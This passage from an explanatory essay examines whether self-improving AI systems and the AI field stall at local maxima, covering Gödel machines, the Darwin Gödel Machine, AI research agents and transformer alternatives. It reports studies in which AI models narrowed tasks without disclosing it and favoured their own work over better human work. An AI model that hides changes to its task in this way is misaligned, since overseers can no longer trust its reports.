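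The experiment was also not recursive, because the improved Nemotron never took over the work of improving itself. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes the gains as modest and quotes Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, who calls the idea of AI generating better and better AIs by itself "nonsense". He argues that a system would also have to improve its own training and hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. A-Evolve-Training shows that agents can do some of the work of improving training, but it has little bearing on hardware or real-world testing.

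### The ceiling of a frozen model

If a model's weights never change, they may set a limit that no scaffold can pass. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) compares the model to a craftsman's hands and the scaffold to the workshop. Better tools extend what the hands can do but don't make them more dexterous.

Their argument gives each piece of work a quality score between 0 and 1 and makes two assumptions. The first is that rewriting the scaffold can enlarge the set of changes the agent is able to make, even though the weights W stay the same. The second is that there is a highest quality, V*(W), that the model can reach with any scaffold it is able to build. If the system starts at quality V₀ and round t adds a gain of ηₜ, then

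η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ V*(W) − V₀

The gains must therefore shrink towards zero eventually. For example, with a starting quality of 0.2 and a ceiling of 0.7, at most 50 rounds can each add 0.01 or more. But the inequality does not determine when those rounds occur. An agent might write a tool for running tests in isolation, use it to check repairs it could not check before, and so reach new improvements. The set of reachable changes could keep growing in this way for a long time before the ceiling has any effect.

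The argument depends mostly on its second assumption, that a ceiling exists. The rest follows by arithmetic, but the argument does not establish how high the ceiling is, and it could be very high. A model that plays chess badly can write a chess program that plays well. Human brains have probably changed little since the invention of writing, yet writing, mathematics and computers have enormously increased what people can do with them. If an agent can train a second model and hand the work over to it, the first model's weights no longer limit the whole system.

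Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also measured how quickly gains shrink. They gave agents based on two Claude models up to four rounds to fix each of 55 software problems. With the stronger model, the average gain fell from 0.156 to 0.068 and then to 0.029. But problems the agent had already solved counted as zero gain, which would have lowered the later averages even without a ceiling on improvement. In a separate study of real programming work, they found that edits get smaller over a session, and that human programmers showed the same pattern before AI tools existed.

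To separate these explanations, they propose keeping the model fixed and giving it four increasingly capable scaffolds. The last would let the agent write tools and keep them for later rounds. If a better scaffold let the agent solve problems it had never solved in many attempts, the set of reachable changes would have grown. They have not run this experiment.

They compared 30 runs that used different prompts and random choices but models from the same family. On 23 of the 55 problems, more than half of the runs failed, and on some problems all 30 failed. This should worry anyone who relies on an archive for diversity, because even hundreds of agents with different scaffolds may fail on the same problems if they share a model.

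### How soon do published loops level off?

There is no good count of how often self-improvement loops level off, or after how many rounds. Chen and colleagues give no figure for either in their July 2026 survey, though they conclude that training loops collapse unless developers work to prevent it. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) states that most loops level off rapidly, but it gives only one example, Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers and stops improving after a few rounds.

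Results vary between experiments. *ImProver 2* (2026) trains a model on its own rewritten proofs. Most of the improvement comes in the first two or three rounds, and then the results level off or get worse. *Better, Faster* (2026) reports five rounds of self-training on medical questions. Two older methods improved and then declined, while a newer one that collected more difficult examples kept improving by smaller and smaller amounts. The Darwin Gödel Machine was still building on a new line of agents after round 56.

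These numbers are hard to compare because a "round" can mean one edit to a prompt or several days of training. Researchers also tend to stop when the money runs out. If that happens after five rounds, a loop that would have stalled at round 10 looks the same as one that would have continued to round 1,000.

An experiment by Chen and colleagues helps to explain the quick plateaus. Models criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds without outside information, and the amount of new content in each revision fell by 55%. A single outside check in the third round restarted their progress. These models stalled because they had run out of information, not because they had reached a local maximum.

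### What makes the gains run out?

Some plateaus may be illusions caused by noisy tests. Suppose 20 agents can each solve half of all tasks, and each is tested on 60. The luckiest will typically score about 62%. If the system treats that as the score to beat, it will usually reject a new agent that can really solve 55%, so it will seem stuck at a local maximum even though it has just found a better design. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) found that loops consistently overestimate progress for this reason, and that detecting a gain of a few points takes a few hundred test items. The self-rewriting agents were often tested on 60 or fewer.

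A saturated benchmark has a similar effect. The Mendel machine's best agent failed only about four of the Polyglot tasks in its sample, so further improvement could add at most 7 points. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) presents a training system designed for this problem. When the system's gains stay below a threshold for several rounds, it first analyses its errors in more detail, then tries harder problems, and then moves to related tasks. If progress resumes, the old test was no longer informative. But saturation cannot explain why the Darwin Gödel Machine ended at 50% on SWE-bench, since half the tasks were still unsolved.

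The small size of that experiment is the most likely explanation. The system produced 80 agents in two weeks, and nearly half of them could no longer edit code. The Mendel machine produced 24 agents, and A-Evolve-Training ran for four rounds. None of the three experiments ran long enough to show that its system had stopped improving for good. Each system was still improving late in its run or had little room left to improve on its tests.

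The frozen model was also a limit, but not the only one. When Zhang and colleagues gave the best SWE-bench agent a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its score rose from 50% to 59.5%. With the original scaffold, the newer model scored only 19%, slightly less than the old model had with that scaffold. The newer model therefore helped on this test only after the scaffold had improved, and a system that could change only its model would have had no reason to switch.

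That leaves local maxima, for which the evidence is real but limited. The version that always returned to its best agent fell behind the version with an archive, and Xiao and colleagues, by swapping parts, found a case where two parts had to change together. Keeping weaker agents solved the first problem, and replacing both parts at once solved the second. Today's systems can do both, but in the Darwin Gödel Machine, people made the decision to keep weaker agents.

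## Can a more intelligent system leap to a design that small steps cannot reach?

The Darwin Gödel Machine crossed valleys by building the weaker agents in them. A more intelligent system might skip a valley by working out how good a distant design would be before building it. Chalmers called this "hill-leaping". Yudkowsky's example of the wheel gives the main reason to expect it. An engineer can draw a whole wheel, calculate how it will behave, and discard the design if it would perform badly.

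A designer who can make such a leap has a model of how designs behave. Testing a design in the model takes little effort and breaks nothing, so the designer can consider designs that have little in common with any working machine. If greater intelligence makes the model more accurate, the system should be able to make longer leaps as it improves, and there should be fewer local maxima where it can get stuck.

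To leap to a distant design, the designer needs a model that accurately predicts how well designs unlike any it has built will work. Engineers can predict how a new wheel will roll because the same physics applies to every wheel. No comparable theory predicts how intelligent a program will be from its design, and AI developers usually have to train a system to find out how good it is.

Prediction errors also matter more as the search gets wider. Suppose a program that scores 8 evaluates 1,000 distant designs, one of which would score 12 and the rest 4. Its predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 3. A few of the bad designs will get very high predictions by luck, so the design with the highest prediction is the good one only about 30% of the time. With a standard deviation of 1, it would be the good one almost every time.

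Rough predictions can still be useful if the program can build and test some of the designs. With the larger errors, the good design is among the top ten predictions about 63% of the time and among the top 100 about 92% of the time. Building 100 designs takes much less work than building 1,000, but the program still needs a test that can distinguish a design that scores 12 from one that scores 4.

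So a system could leap by guessing and then testing. It could also try to prove in advance that the leap will pay off.

### A program that proves before it leaps

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical program that relies on proof. The program starts with a proof searcher and a problem solver, which can be any ordinary learning program. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, the resources each operation uses and whatever is known about its environment. They also include a utility function, typically the expected total reward over the rest of the program's lifetime.

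The machine improves itself in three steps:

1. The searcher generates a program that would rewrite the machine, together with an attempted proof about it.
2. It checks whether the proof establishes that running the rewrite now would bring higher expected utility than leaving the machine as it is.
3. If so, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace any part of its code, including the searcher. If not, the search continues.

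This differs from ordinary hill-climbing because "leaving the machine as it is" includes letting it go on searching. Suppose the machine earns 8 points a day and has 100 days left. It finds a rewrite that would earn 9 points a day, or 900 in total, but would delete the searcher and so prevent further improvements. Suppose the axioms also imply that another 20 days of searching would lead to a design that earns 12 points a day. Waiting would then bring 20 × 8 + 80 × 12 = 1,120 points, so the machine can't prove that the first rewrite is better, and it keeps searching. With only 25 days left, the first rewrite would bring 225 points and waiting would bring 220, so the machine would accept the first rewrite.

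The machine can also accept a temporary loss. Schmidhuber gives the example of a machine with a 100-year lifetime that spends 10 years building faster hardware, because it can prove that the later gains will outweigh the lost time. A relaxed version of the machine accepts any rewrite that it can prove is no worse than waiting, so it could also drift across flat regions.

Schmidhuber proved that, if the axioms are consistent, any rewrite a Gödel machine carries out has higher utility than waiting for its searcher to produce an alternative. He calls such a rewrite "globally optimal" and adds "no local maxima!" This is true only in a narrow sense, because the theorem compares the rewrite with what the machine's own searcher would find later, not with every possible design. It rules out accepting a small gain that blocks a larger one the searcher would have found, but it doesn't guarantee that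 the searcher will find a larger one. If a Gödel machine starts at the 8 in the row of six designs and never finds a proof about the 12, it will stay at 8 without contradicting the theorem, which applies only to rewrites the machine carries out.

The result also depends on the utility function. The machine can replace that function, but only if it can prove that the replacement is better according to the old one. If the old function gives a bad design a high score, the machine may prove that the design is an improvement, adopt it, and then have no reason to correct the mistake.

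### Unprovable and expensive improvements

The logician Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The usefulness of some rewrites may be unprovable for this reason, and a Gödel machine has to ignore those rewrites even with unlimited computing power. Schmidhuber acknowledges that one can construct environments in which the machine can never prove that any rewrite is useful.

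Rice's theorem suggests an even tighter limit, since it implies that no general procedure can decide any nontrivial question about what programs compute. Schmidhuber replies that the theorem concerns infinite classes of functions, whereas a real machine deals with a limited number of events in a limited life. This is a good reply, because a question that no general procedure can decide may still be easy to answer for a particular program.

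Search time is probably the more serious limit. The initial searcher divides its time among all possible proof-generating programs and gives shorter programs a larger share. If the programming language has 10 instructions, a particular program of 20 instructions gets about one part in 10^20 of the time. Even if that program needed only a microsecond to finish its proof, the search would take on the order of 3 million years to reach that proof. Schmidhuber calls the searcher optimal because the delay multiplies the running time by a constant, however hard the problem is. The machine can rewrite its searcher to make it faster, but the slow initial searcher has to find the first such rewrite.

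A short proof may be enough to show that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the moment it takes to install the change, without calculating the machine's expected utility either way. But proving that a completely different learning algorithm would make the machine a better researcher would probably require axioms about how research works. Proofs therefore seem easier to find for small changes than for leaps.

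Schmidhuber argues in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* that if there is no provably useful way to rewrite a Gödel machine, humans won't find one either. That is true if it means humans won't find a proof, but people rarely prove that an improvement will work before they try it. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved through changes that nobody had proved useful. A Gödel machine can do experiments too, but it still has to prove, given the results, that a change is worthwhile.

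### Do AI researchers abandon a failing approach?

A system that guesses and tests needs to drop its bad guesses. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents do this when they work as researchers. They gave an agent the main question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. The agent also got six days, $3,000 of language model credit, and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's paper as if they were reviewing it for the conference. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

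One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the tables of data given to a model have changed in character. Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and did all the engineering themselves, including hundreds of experiments. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and dropped them quickly, beginning with the most ambitious. Both gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after that. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, then wrote a paper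 arguing that no detector of the kind it had been looking for could exist.

Finney doubted that a system as intelligent as a human could tell from the inside that it was stuck. These agents had outside feedback from a separate AI reviewer, which read each draft without seeing the work behind it and never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the problems that the human reviewers raised later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of their other reviewing tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

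Each agent kept making small edits to a weak paper when no small edit could make it a good one. Starting again would have meant crossing a narrow valley in the landscape, because the agent would have had to give up a finished draft and have nothing to show for a day or two. Neither agent did this, although both could easily have afforded to, since they finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. They could also have given the question to a fresh subagent that knew nothing about the failed approaches, but they rarely used subagents this way.

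GPT-5.6 Sol made almost the opposite mistake when Kirgis and colleagues gave it the question about tables. It kept trying different hypotheses until it had spent most of its $3,000, so it could not test its best idea properly. It ran out of money in just over two days, and its paper had many of the same faults. Neither model was good at deciding when to explore and when to commit to an idea, as a good researcher must.

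In a part of the study more relevant to self-improvement, Kirgis and colleagues asked a newer model, Claude Fable 5, to improve the agents' scaffold after some trial runs failed. The model made broad changes based on a single example, and none of them seemed to fix the main problems. In effect, it repeated the agents' mistake of drawing large conclusions from too little evidence.

Two questions are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. The agents also had to submit a paper whatever they found, which may have pushed them towards writing up negative results. Kirgis and colleagues disagree with one another about whether the agents failed because they lacked creativity or because they got stuck on their early conclusions. They also disclose that some members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent.

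Newer models had similar trouble in a larger test. Inc. Russia reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. None of the 135 papers met all the requirements set by the scientists who supplied the problems. The models often described a difficulty instead of solving it, and in 21 cases they narrowed the task without disclosing it. More time did not seem to help. One of the weaker models worked for an average of 19.5 hours per problem, while GPT-6 Astra, which ranked first, had a median of 1.3 hours. But GPT-6 Astra also judged the papers, and human scientists agreed with its assessments of scientific quality only about two thirds of the time.

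### Judging an idea before testing it

The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks that its own staff do. The first round covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In October, the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the grading criteria (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

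A month later Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, a large gain. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six models in the new round met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by humans. This preference would be especially harmful in a self-improving system, because an evaluator that favours designs like the current one will tend to reject a leap.

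Agents that choose their own research questions don't seem to choose very ambitious ones either. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a system that took five projects from a question to a finished paper without human research input. AI reviewers judged the papers to be at or near workshop standard but rated them low for novelty and generality.

To leap well, a system must recognise a promising idea before spending time and computing power on it. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu et al., 2026) calls this a fundamental bottleneck that existing tests rarely measure. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured a version of this ability for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals where the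 scores differed by at least two points and the researchers felt strongly confident.

Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and almost all the models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. On a test this size, a model that guesses will often score 5 points above or below 50%, so even Fable 5's result is weak evidence of any ability. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

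The test may underestimate both people and models. A commenter on the *TASTE* post calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that Fable 5 did little reasoning and had no web access. Fable 5 also did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions.

A bigger problem is that the test measures agreement with experts, not whether the research would have succeeded. The researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before they discussed their answers. Even perfect agreement would be the wrong goal if most experts would reject the best ideas.

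### Two discoveries in mathematics

AI systems have recently improved on decades of expert work on two of the most studied problems in computer science. The first concerns 3-SAT. A 3-SAT problem has n variables, each of which can be true or false, and a list of conditions that each involve three of them. The goal is to find out whether some assignment satisfies every condition. There are 2^n possible assignments, so trying them all soon becomes impossible as n grows. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps, where c is some fixed number greater than zero. This is called the exponential time hypothesis.

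OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. Lance Fortnow explains the result on the blog Computational Complexity, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a much smaller factor, the new algorithm takes

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

steps. If we leave out the constant hidden by the O and use logarithms to base 2, the exponent is n multiplied by (log log n)/√(log n). That fraction is 1 when n is 65,536, three quarters when n is 2^64, and one half when n is 2^256. It falls towards zero, so no fixed c can survive, but it falls extremely slowly. Impagliazzo told the news agency AFP that the result would have no immediate consequences for almost anyone outside the field.

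Not all experts had believed the hypothesis. In the AFP interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Paturi says he was surprised, but Ryan Williams of MIT, a longstanding sceptic, says he felt vindicated. Still, nobody had refuted it in 27 years, and hundreds of studies had relied on it. Within days of the first proof, two other researchers posted simpler ones. Reaching a new region was much harder than improving on the first design there.

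The hypothesis implied that algorithms for 3-SAT had an absolute limit. Researchers could not have told from past progress whether that limit was real or they had simply not found a better kind of algorithm. The refutation is like finding the design that scores 12 in the row of six after years of treating 8 as the highest score.

The second problem is matrix multiplication. Multiplying two 4-by-4 tables of numbers takes 64 multiplications with the method taught in school and 49 with a method Volker Strassen published in 1969. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a method for complex numbers that takes 48. Kirgis and colleagues describe AlphaEvolve as an evolutionary search in which a language model proposes programs and the system evaluates them automatically. It therefore found the method through many rounds of proposing and testing rather than in a single leap.

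A finished proof, such as the one about 3-SAT, shows much less about how the AI found it. The AI might have leapt straight to the main idea, or tried thousands of approaches and built the proof from small results. The companies also have little reason to announce the problems their models failed to solve. Kirgis and colleagues make the same complaint about AI-written papers that pass peer review, because developers can submit many papers and report only the ones that are accepted. But one success after thousands of failures may be enough for a system to escape a local maximum.

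### Is a reliable check the difference?

A computer can check both of these results. It can go through a formal proof line by line and multiply out AlphaEvolve's formulas to confirm that they always give the right answer. Apart from bugs like the one Genewein and colleagues describe, the checker accepts valid proofs and rejects invalid ones, regardless of what experts expected or how persuasive the proofs look. The system can therefore make any number of wild guesses and lose only computing time.

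Guessing is dangerous without a reliable check. Suppose the program with 1,000 distant designs builds the 100 that look best, including the one that scores 12, but its test wrongly passes 5% of bad designs. The good design will pass, but so will about five bad ones. If the program picks one of these six at random, it will probably replace itself with a design that scores half as much as the current one.

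AI research offers a closer comparison than mathematics, because agents do much better at it when they have a score to improve. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which agents beat human experts at speeding up the training of small language models and at using weaker models to train stronger ones. In AIDE2, another experiment they cite, an AI system improved the tools and instructions of an automated research program. An outer loop tested each change on separate benchmarks and kept those that scored better. Claude Fable 5 had a similar task, revising the scaffold for the shadow evaluations, but it worked from records of failed runs instead of a score, and its changes did not seem to help.

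The contrast strongly suggests that the check matters, but doesn't prove it. Tasks with a score also tend to be narrower, and agents can make many more attempts at them. For these tasks, someone has already done some of the hardest work by choosing the problem and deciding how to measure success. The mathematical results also came from different models than the shadow evaluations, possibly with much larger budgets.

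A correct verdict is not always enough either. The agents in the shadow evaluations carried on after receiving correct rejections. In an automated search, a program discards the failures, so the agent cannot continue with them. A similar rule could have forced the research agents to start again after, for example, three rejections in a row. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive worked in much the same way, returning to neglected agents whether or not the current one would have continued.

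Such a rule needs a reviewer that would accept a good paper. Kirgis and colleagues point out that their AI reviewers may reject everything, since they never saw a good paper from the agents. An agent whose reviewer rejected everything would restart until its money ran out. Researchers could test the reviewer by giving it the original teams' papers as well as the agents', without revealing which was which. If it could tell them apart, they could rerun the shadow evaluations with forced restarts and see whether the papers improved.

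### Leaping to a different kind of mind

Some parts of an AI system are about as easy to check as a proof. If a new subroutine gives the same outputs in half the time, it is better, however strange its code looks. The checker doesn't have to be as capable as the designer, since a simple program can verify a proof it could never have found. A system can therefore safely accept a leap it doesn't fully understand, as long as the leap comes with evidence the system can check in this way.

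No such evidence exists for a whole new mind. A system can measure a successor's skill at mathematics in an afternoon, but it may need years to find out whether the successor chooses better research projects. If training and testing each new kind of AI takes a month, trying the 100 most promising designs one after another would take more than eight years. Trying only the top ten would take ten months, with about a 63% chance of including the good one in the earlier example. Better foresight would therefore make redesign much faster, but the TASTE results suggest that today's models would choose little better than chance, at least between research proposals.

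Leaps are therefore likely to come first in the parts of a system that are easy to check, such as its algorithms and the efficiency of its training. A system could make several such leaps and still be at a local maximum in its overall design. It might escape if its progress in mathematics led to a theory for predicting how well a mind would work from its design, as physics does for wheels. It could also practise foresight by predicting the result of each training run and then comparing the prediction with what happened. This would test its foresight reliably, but only once per training run and only on designs it had already chosen to build.

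## Could the whole field be stuck on one kind of model?

People still decide which AI designs get built, and most developers of language models have chosen the transformer, a kind of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. We can treat AI research as a search in which each design is a kind of model, its score is the model's performance, and a move is a research project that tries something different. The field could then be at a local maximum.

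To predict the next token (a word or part of a word), a transformer's attention layers compare the current token with earlier ones. This makes the transformer good at finding details in a text, but a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. Older recurrent networks keep a summary of fixed size as they read, so ten times the text takes only ten times the work. But they can lose details, and the classic versions had to process tokens one after another even during training, while a transformer can train on all the tokens in a text at once. Dubach argues in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* that the transformer won because this suits graphics processing units (GPUs), which are built to do many calculations in parallel.

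### How a better design can look worse

A research idea wins the "hardware lottery" when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) introduced the term and argued that such luck has often decided which ideas in computing succeed.

Suppose a new kind of network needs half as many calculations as a transformer to reach the same quality, but current chips do those calculations at a fifth of the speed. Training it takes two and a half times as long, so it looks like the worse design. On a chip made for it, training would take half as long as the transformer's. But Hooker puts the cost of developing a new chip at $30–80 million and two to three years, and few companies would spend that on a design that trains more slowly on the chips they have. The network and the chip have to change together,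 like the memory and the planner in the earlier example, but different companies usually make networks and chips.

Hooker's example is capsule networks, which aimed to fix weaknesses in standard image-recognition networks, such as difficulty with rotated objects. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs, which are optimised for multiplying matrices. Capsule networks may not be better than standard ones, but finding out takes a lot of computing time.

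Software, skills, data and benchmarks can have the same effect. Programmers have spent years speeding up the code for attention, and researchers have learned which settings make a transformer train well. Most of the available data is text, which is more useful to a model that predicts words than to one that learns by acting. Benchmarks tend to cover what current models can nearly do, so a different kind of model may get little credit for its strengths. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that text diffusion, which typically drafts a whole passage and then refines it, could be a better approach that researchers are neglecting because they lack efficient hardware for it.

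### How neural networks got out

Neural networks once lost the hardware lottery themselves. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but Hooker estimates that deep networks took three decades to become widely accepted as promising. Ordinary processors ran instructions in sequence and had a narrow channel to memory, so training networks with many layers was impractical. Most AI research concerned symbolic systems, which reason with explicit rules. Students learned Lisp and Prolog, which were good for writing such rules but awkward for neural networks. Most of the specialised computers built at the time also favoured logic programs, and the few chips for neural networks failed because their market was too small.

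The way out was the GPU, a chip developed for video game graphics. In the 2000s, researchers discovered that GPUs were very good at training neural networks. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

This shows that a field can escape, but it isn't very reassuring, because the escape took decades and nobody planned it. The hardware existed because gamers paid for it. Large collections of labelled images appeared around the same time, so hardware was probably not the whole explanation. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different machines.

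### Where the critics would look instead

Llion Jones, who co-wrote the paper that introduced the transformer, thinks the field is making this kind of mistake again. In an October 2025 talk covered in VentureBeat's *Sakana AI's CTO says he's absolutely sick of transformers*, he blamed pressure from investors and competition between researchers. He advised anyone doing standard AI research to assume that three or four other groups are working on much the same thing. He recalled that researchers had spent years making small improvements to recurrent networks, and that the transformer soon made most of that work seem irrelevant. He also argued that more people would be looking for something better if transformers were worse.

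Jones doesn't claim to know what should replace the transformer. His company, Sakana AI, is exploring several ideas, including a "continuous thought machine" that adds brain-like synchronisation to a neural network. He told MUFG, a Japanese bank, that he had not become "anti-Transformer" and still saw major advances in coding agents.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objects more specifically that a language model's weights stop changing once training ends. He believes that the world is too complicated for any model to learn in advance, so an intelligent system has to keep learning from its own experience. In Patel's 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he accepted that researchers could in principle start with human knowledge and add this kind of learning later, but said that in practice they get locked into the approach they started with.

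He and Khurram Javed describe the two main parts of his alternative in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. First, each weight gets its own learning speed, which the system also learns, so that a new lesson changes only a few weights and leaves old knowledge intact. Second, the system keeps adding new units with random weights, because a network gradually loses the variety it started with. Javed says that developers would have to train a new model from scratch to use these methods. A company that switched would therefore have to set aside its best model and pay for a large training run with a less proven method.

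Yann LeCun, who helped develop the networks behind modern computer vision, thinks language models lack a way to predict the consequences of their actions. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports his proposal to build "world models", which predict those consequences so that the system can plan. Predicting every pixel of a video is hopeless because too many details are unpredictable. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* explains that his design, JEPA, ignores those details and predicts an abstract description of what comes next.

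François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, proposes the biggest change. Summify's *François Chollet*, a summary of a 2026 interview, describes his plan to stop adjusting weights and instead search for the shortest symbolic model that explains the data, using a new method called "symbolic descent". He expects such models to need much less data and handle new situations better, but gives the approach a 10–15% chance of success.

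Some of these alternatives differ from the transformer much more than others. LeCun's and Sutton's are still neural networks and could use much of the same hardware, while Chollet's would also replace the training method. All four critics work on rival approaches at their own companies, so they stand to gain if they are right, though companies that sell language models have much more money at stake. The critics also disagree about what the better design is, which is much harder to get right than the claim that one exists.

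### Has the design really stood still?

Some of the criticism has already become less convincing. Summify recounts that language models at first scored below 10% on Chollet's ARC benchmark, a set of visual puzzles, even as they grew much larger. Reasoning models then did much better, and agents trained with reinforcement learning mastered a harder version. Chollet replies that they succeeded because they could check their answers, not because they had become better at handling new problems. A third version tests how efficiently agents learn unfamiliar games. Still, the early plateau had looked like a limit of language models, and developers got past it by changing how they trained and used the models, without abandoning the transformer.

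LeCun's objection is also hard to reconcile with what AI agents can now do. Genewein and colleagues cite, for example, the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. An agent can do such work without predicting every consequence, because it can run the code and fix the errors. Trial and error is harder for a robot that might break something, so LeCun's argument is stronger for physical tasks.

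Patel disputes Sutton's claim that language models are a dead end. In StationLM's *Dwarkesh Podcast*, he compares human text to fossil fuels, which were finite but still useful for building a civilisation. He expects language models to reach human-level general intelligence first and then build successors that learn as Sutton proposes. The transformer would then be a step towards a higher peak, but only if language models can design something so different from themselves.

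Genewein and colleagues suggest that the current approach could continue to develop smoothly, mostly as researchers add components rather than replace them. They treat continual learning and world models as possible extensions of today's systems, whereas Sutton and LeCun present them as reasons to start again. Genewein and colleagues expect a more radical change when improvements to the current approach run out. If Hooker is right, the field might then have to wait many years for the hardware an alternative needs.

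### What happens when researchers replace most of the attention?

Developers have also changed attention, the transformer's central component. Hybrid models keep some attention layers and replace the rest with modern recurrent layers or other forms of "linear attention", whose computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares a hybrid with Olmo 3, a transformer with about 7 billion parameters. Three quarters of Olmo 3's attention layers look back over only a limited stretch of text. Merrill and colleagues replaced those layers with recurrent ones and kept the model's size and training speed almost the same.

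The hybrid matched Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, after training on 49% fewer tokens. It matched Olmo 3's prediction error on web text with 35% fewer. Both models then went through a second stage of training on selected data, followed by a third on long texts:

| Test | Olmo 3 | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, after first stage | 23.3 | 27.0 |
| Code, after first stage | 19.6 | 17.1 |
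| Mathematics, after second stage | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Code, after second stage | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| Texts of 64,000 tokens, after third stage | 70.9 | 76.9 |

The code scores show how a promising design can look worse at first. A team that cared mainly about programming and stopped after the first stage would have rejected the hybrid. The later comparisons are less controlled, because Merrill and colleagues changed the data and some settings for the second stage. But they took most of the first-stage settings from Olmo 3, which may have put the hybrid at a slight disadvantage.

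Replacing some of the transformer's layers improved it, so it was not at a local maximum at this scale. Replacing all of them may weaken the model. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) finds that hybrids consistently reach a lower prediction error than pure transformers for the same amount of computing, but that models with only linear attention are worse at retrieving information. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) points to a theoretical reason. On tasks that require a chain of steps, each depending on the last, even exponentially more linear layers add little to what the full attention layers can do.

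Developers can also convert a trained transformer into a hybrid model by replacing some of its attention layers and then retraining it to recover the lost performance. *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) warns that replacing the wrong layers can do lasting damage. There are about 10.5 million ways to choose which eight attention layers to keep in a 32-layer model. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) defines the best arrangement by its performance after retraining, so a search that judged each arrangement before retraining might reject the best one.

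When they published their results in April 2026, Merrill and colleagues saw no consensus that the benefits of hybrids justified the cost and risk of switching, even though companies had already trained some on as many as 36 trillion tokens. Hybrids are an easy test of whether the field can change course, because their recurrent layers became competitive after researchers redesigned them to train in parallel, so they run well on the same chips as transformers. Their success is little evidence that the field could switch to designs that need different chips or a different training method.

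### Would automated researchers explore more widely?

If AI systems take over much of AI research, the software barrier should fall first. An agent that can translate half a million lines of code in two weeks could also write efficient programs for an unusual kind of network, a job that might now take a team of specialists months. Trying variations would take less work too. Dubach describes how Tobi Lütke, the head of the e-commerce company Shopify, left an automated system running overnight. It ran 37 experiments and produced a model with 0.8 billion parameters that outperformed one with 1.6 billion. Sequoia Capital's *The New Ideas Needed for AGI* reports that Mike Knoop, who co-founded a prize for progress on ARC, thinks the search for new architectures has not yet benefited from large amounts of computing power.

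Overnight experiments have to use small models, and the best design may depend on scale. *Every Attention Matters* found that hybrids with seven linear attention layers for each full attention layer did well at large training budgets. An automated system that ran only small trials might miss designs whose advantages appear only at larger scale, while getting very good at refining the current one.

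AI systems that do research may also inherit the field's habits. They learn from papers that are mostly about existing methods, and in tests they have tended to reuse existing ideas. Genewein and colleagues discuss a possible "abstraction barrier", which would prevent systems trained on human concepts from forming fundamentally new ones. They doubt that a language model trained only on the science available before Newton could arrive at general relativity. But a better AI design may not require fundamentally new concepts. Attention existed before the transformer, and hybrid models combine two known kinds of layer, so a system that only recombined existing ideas could still find important improvements.

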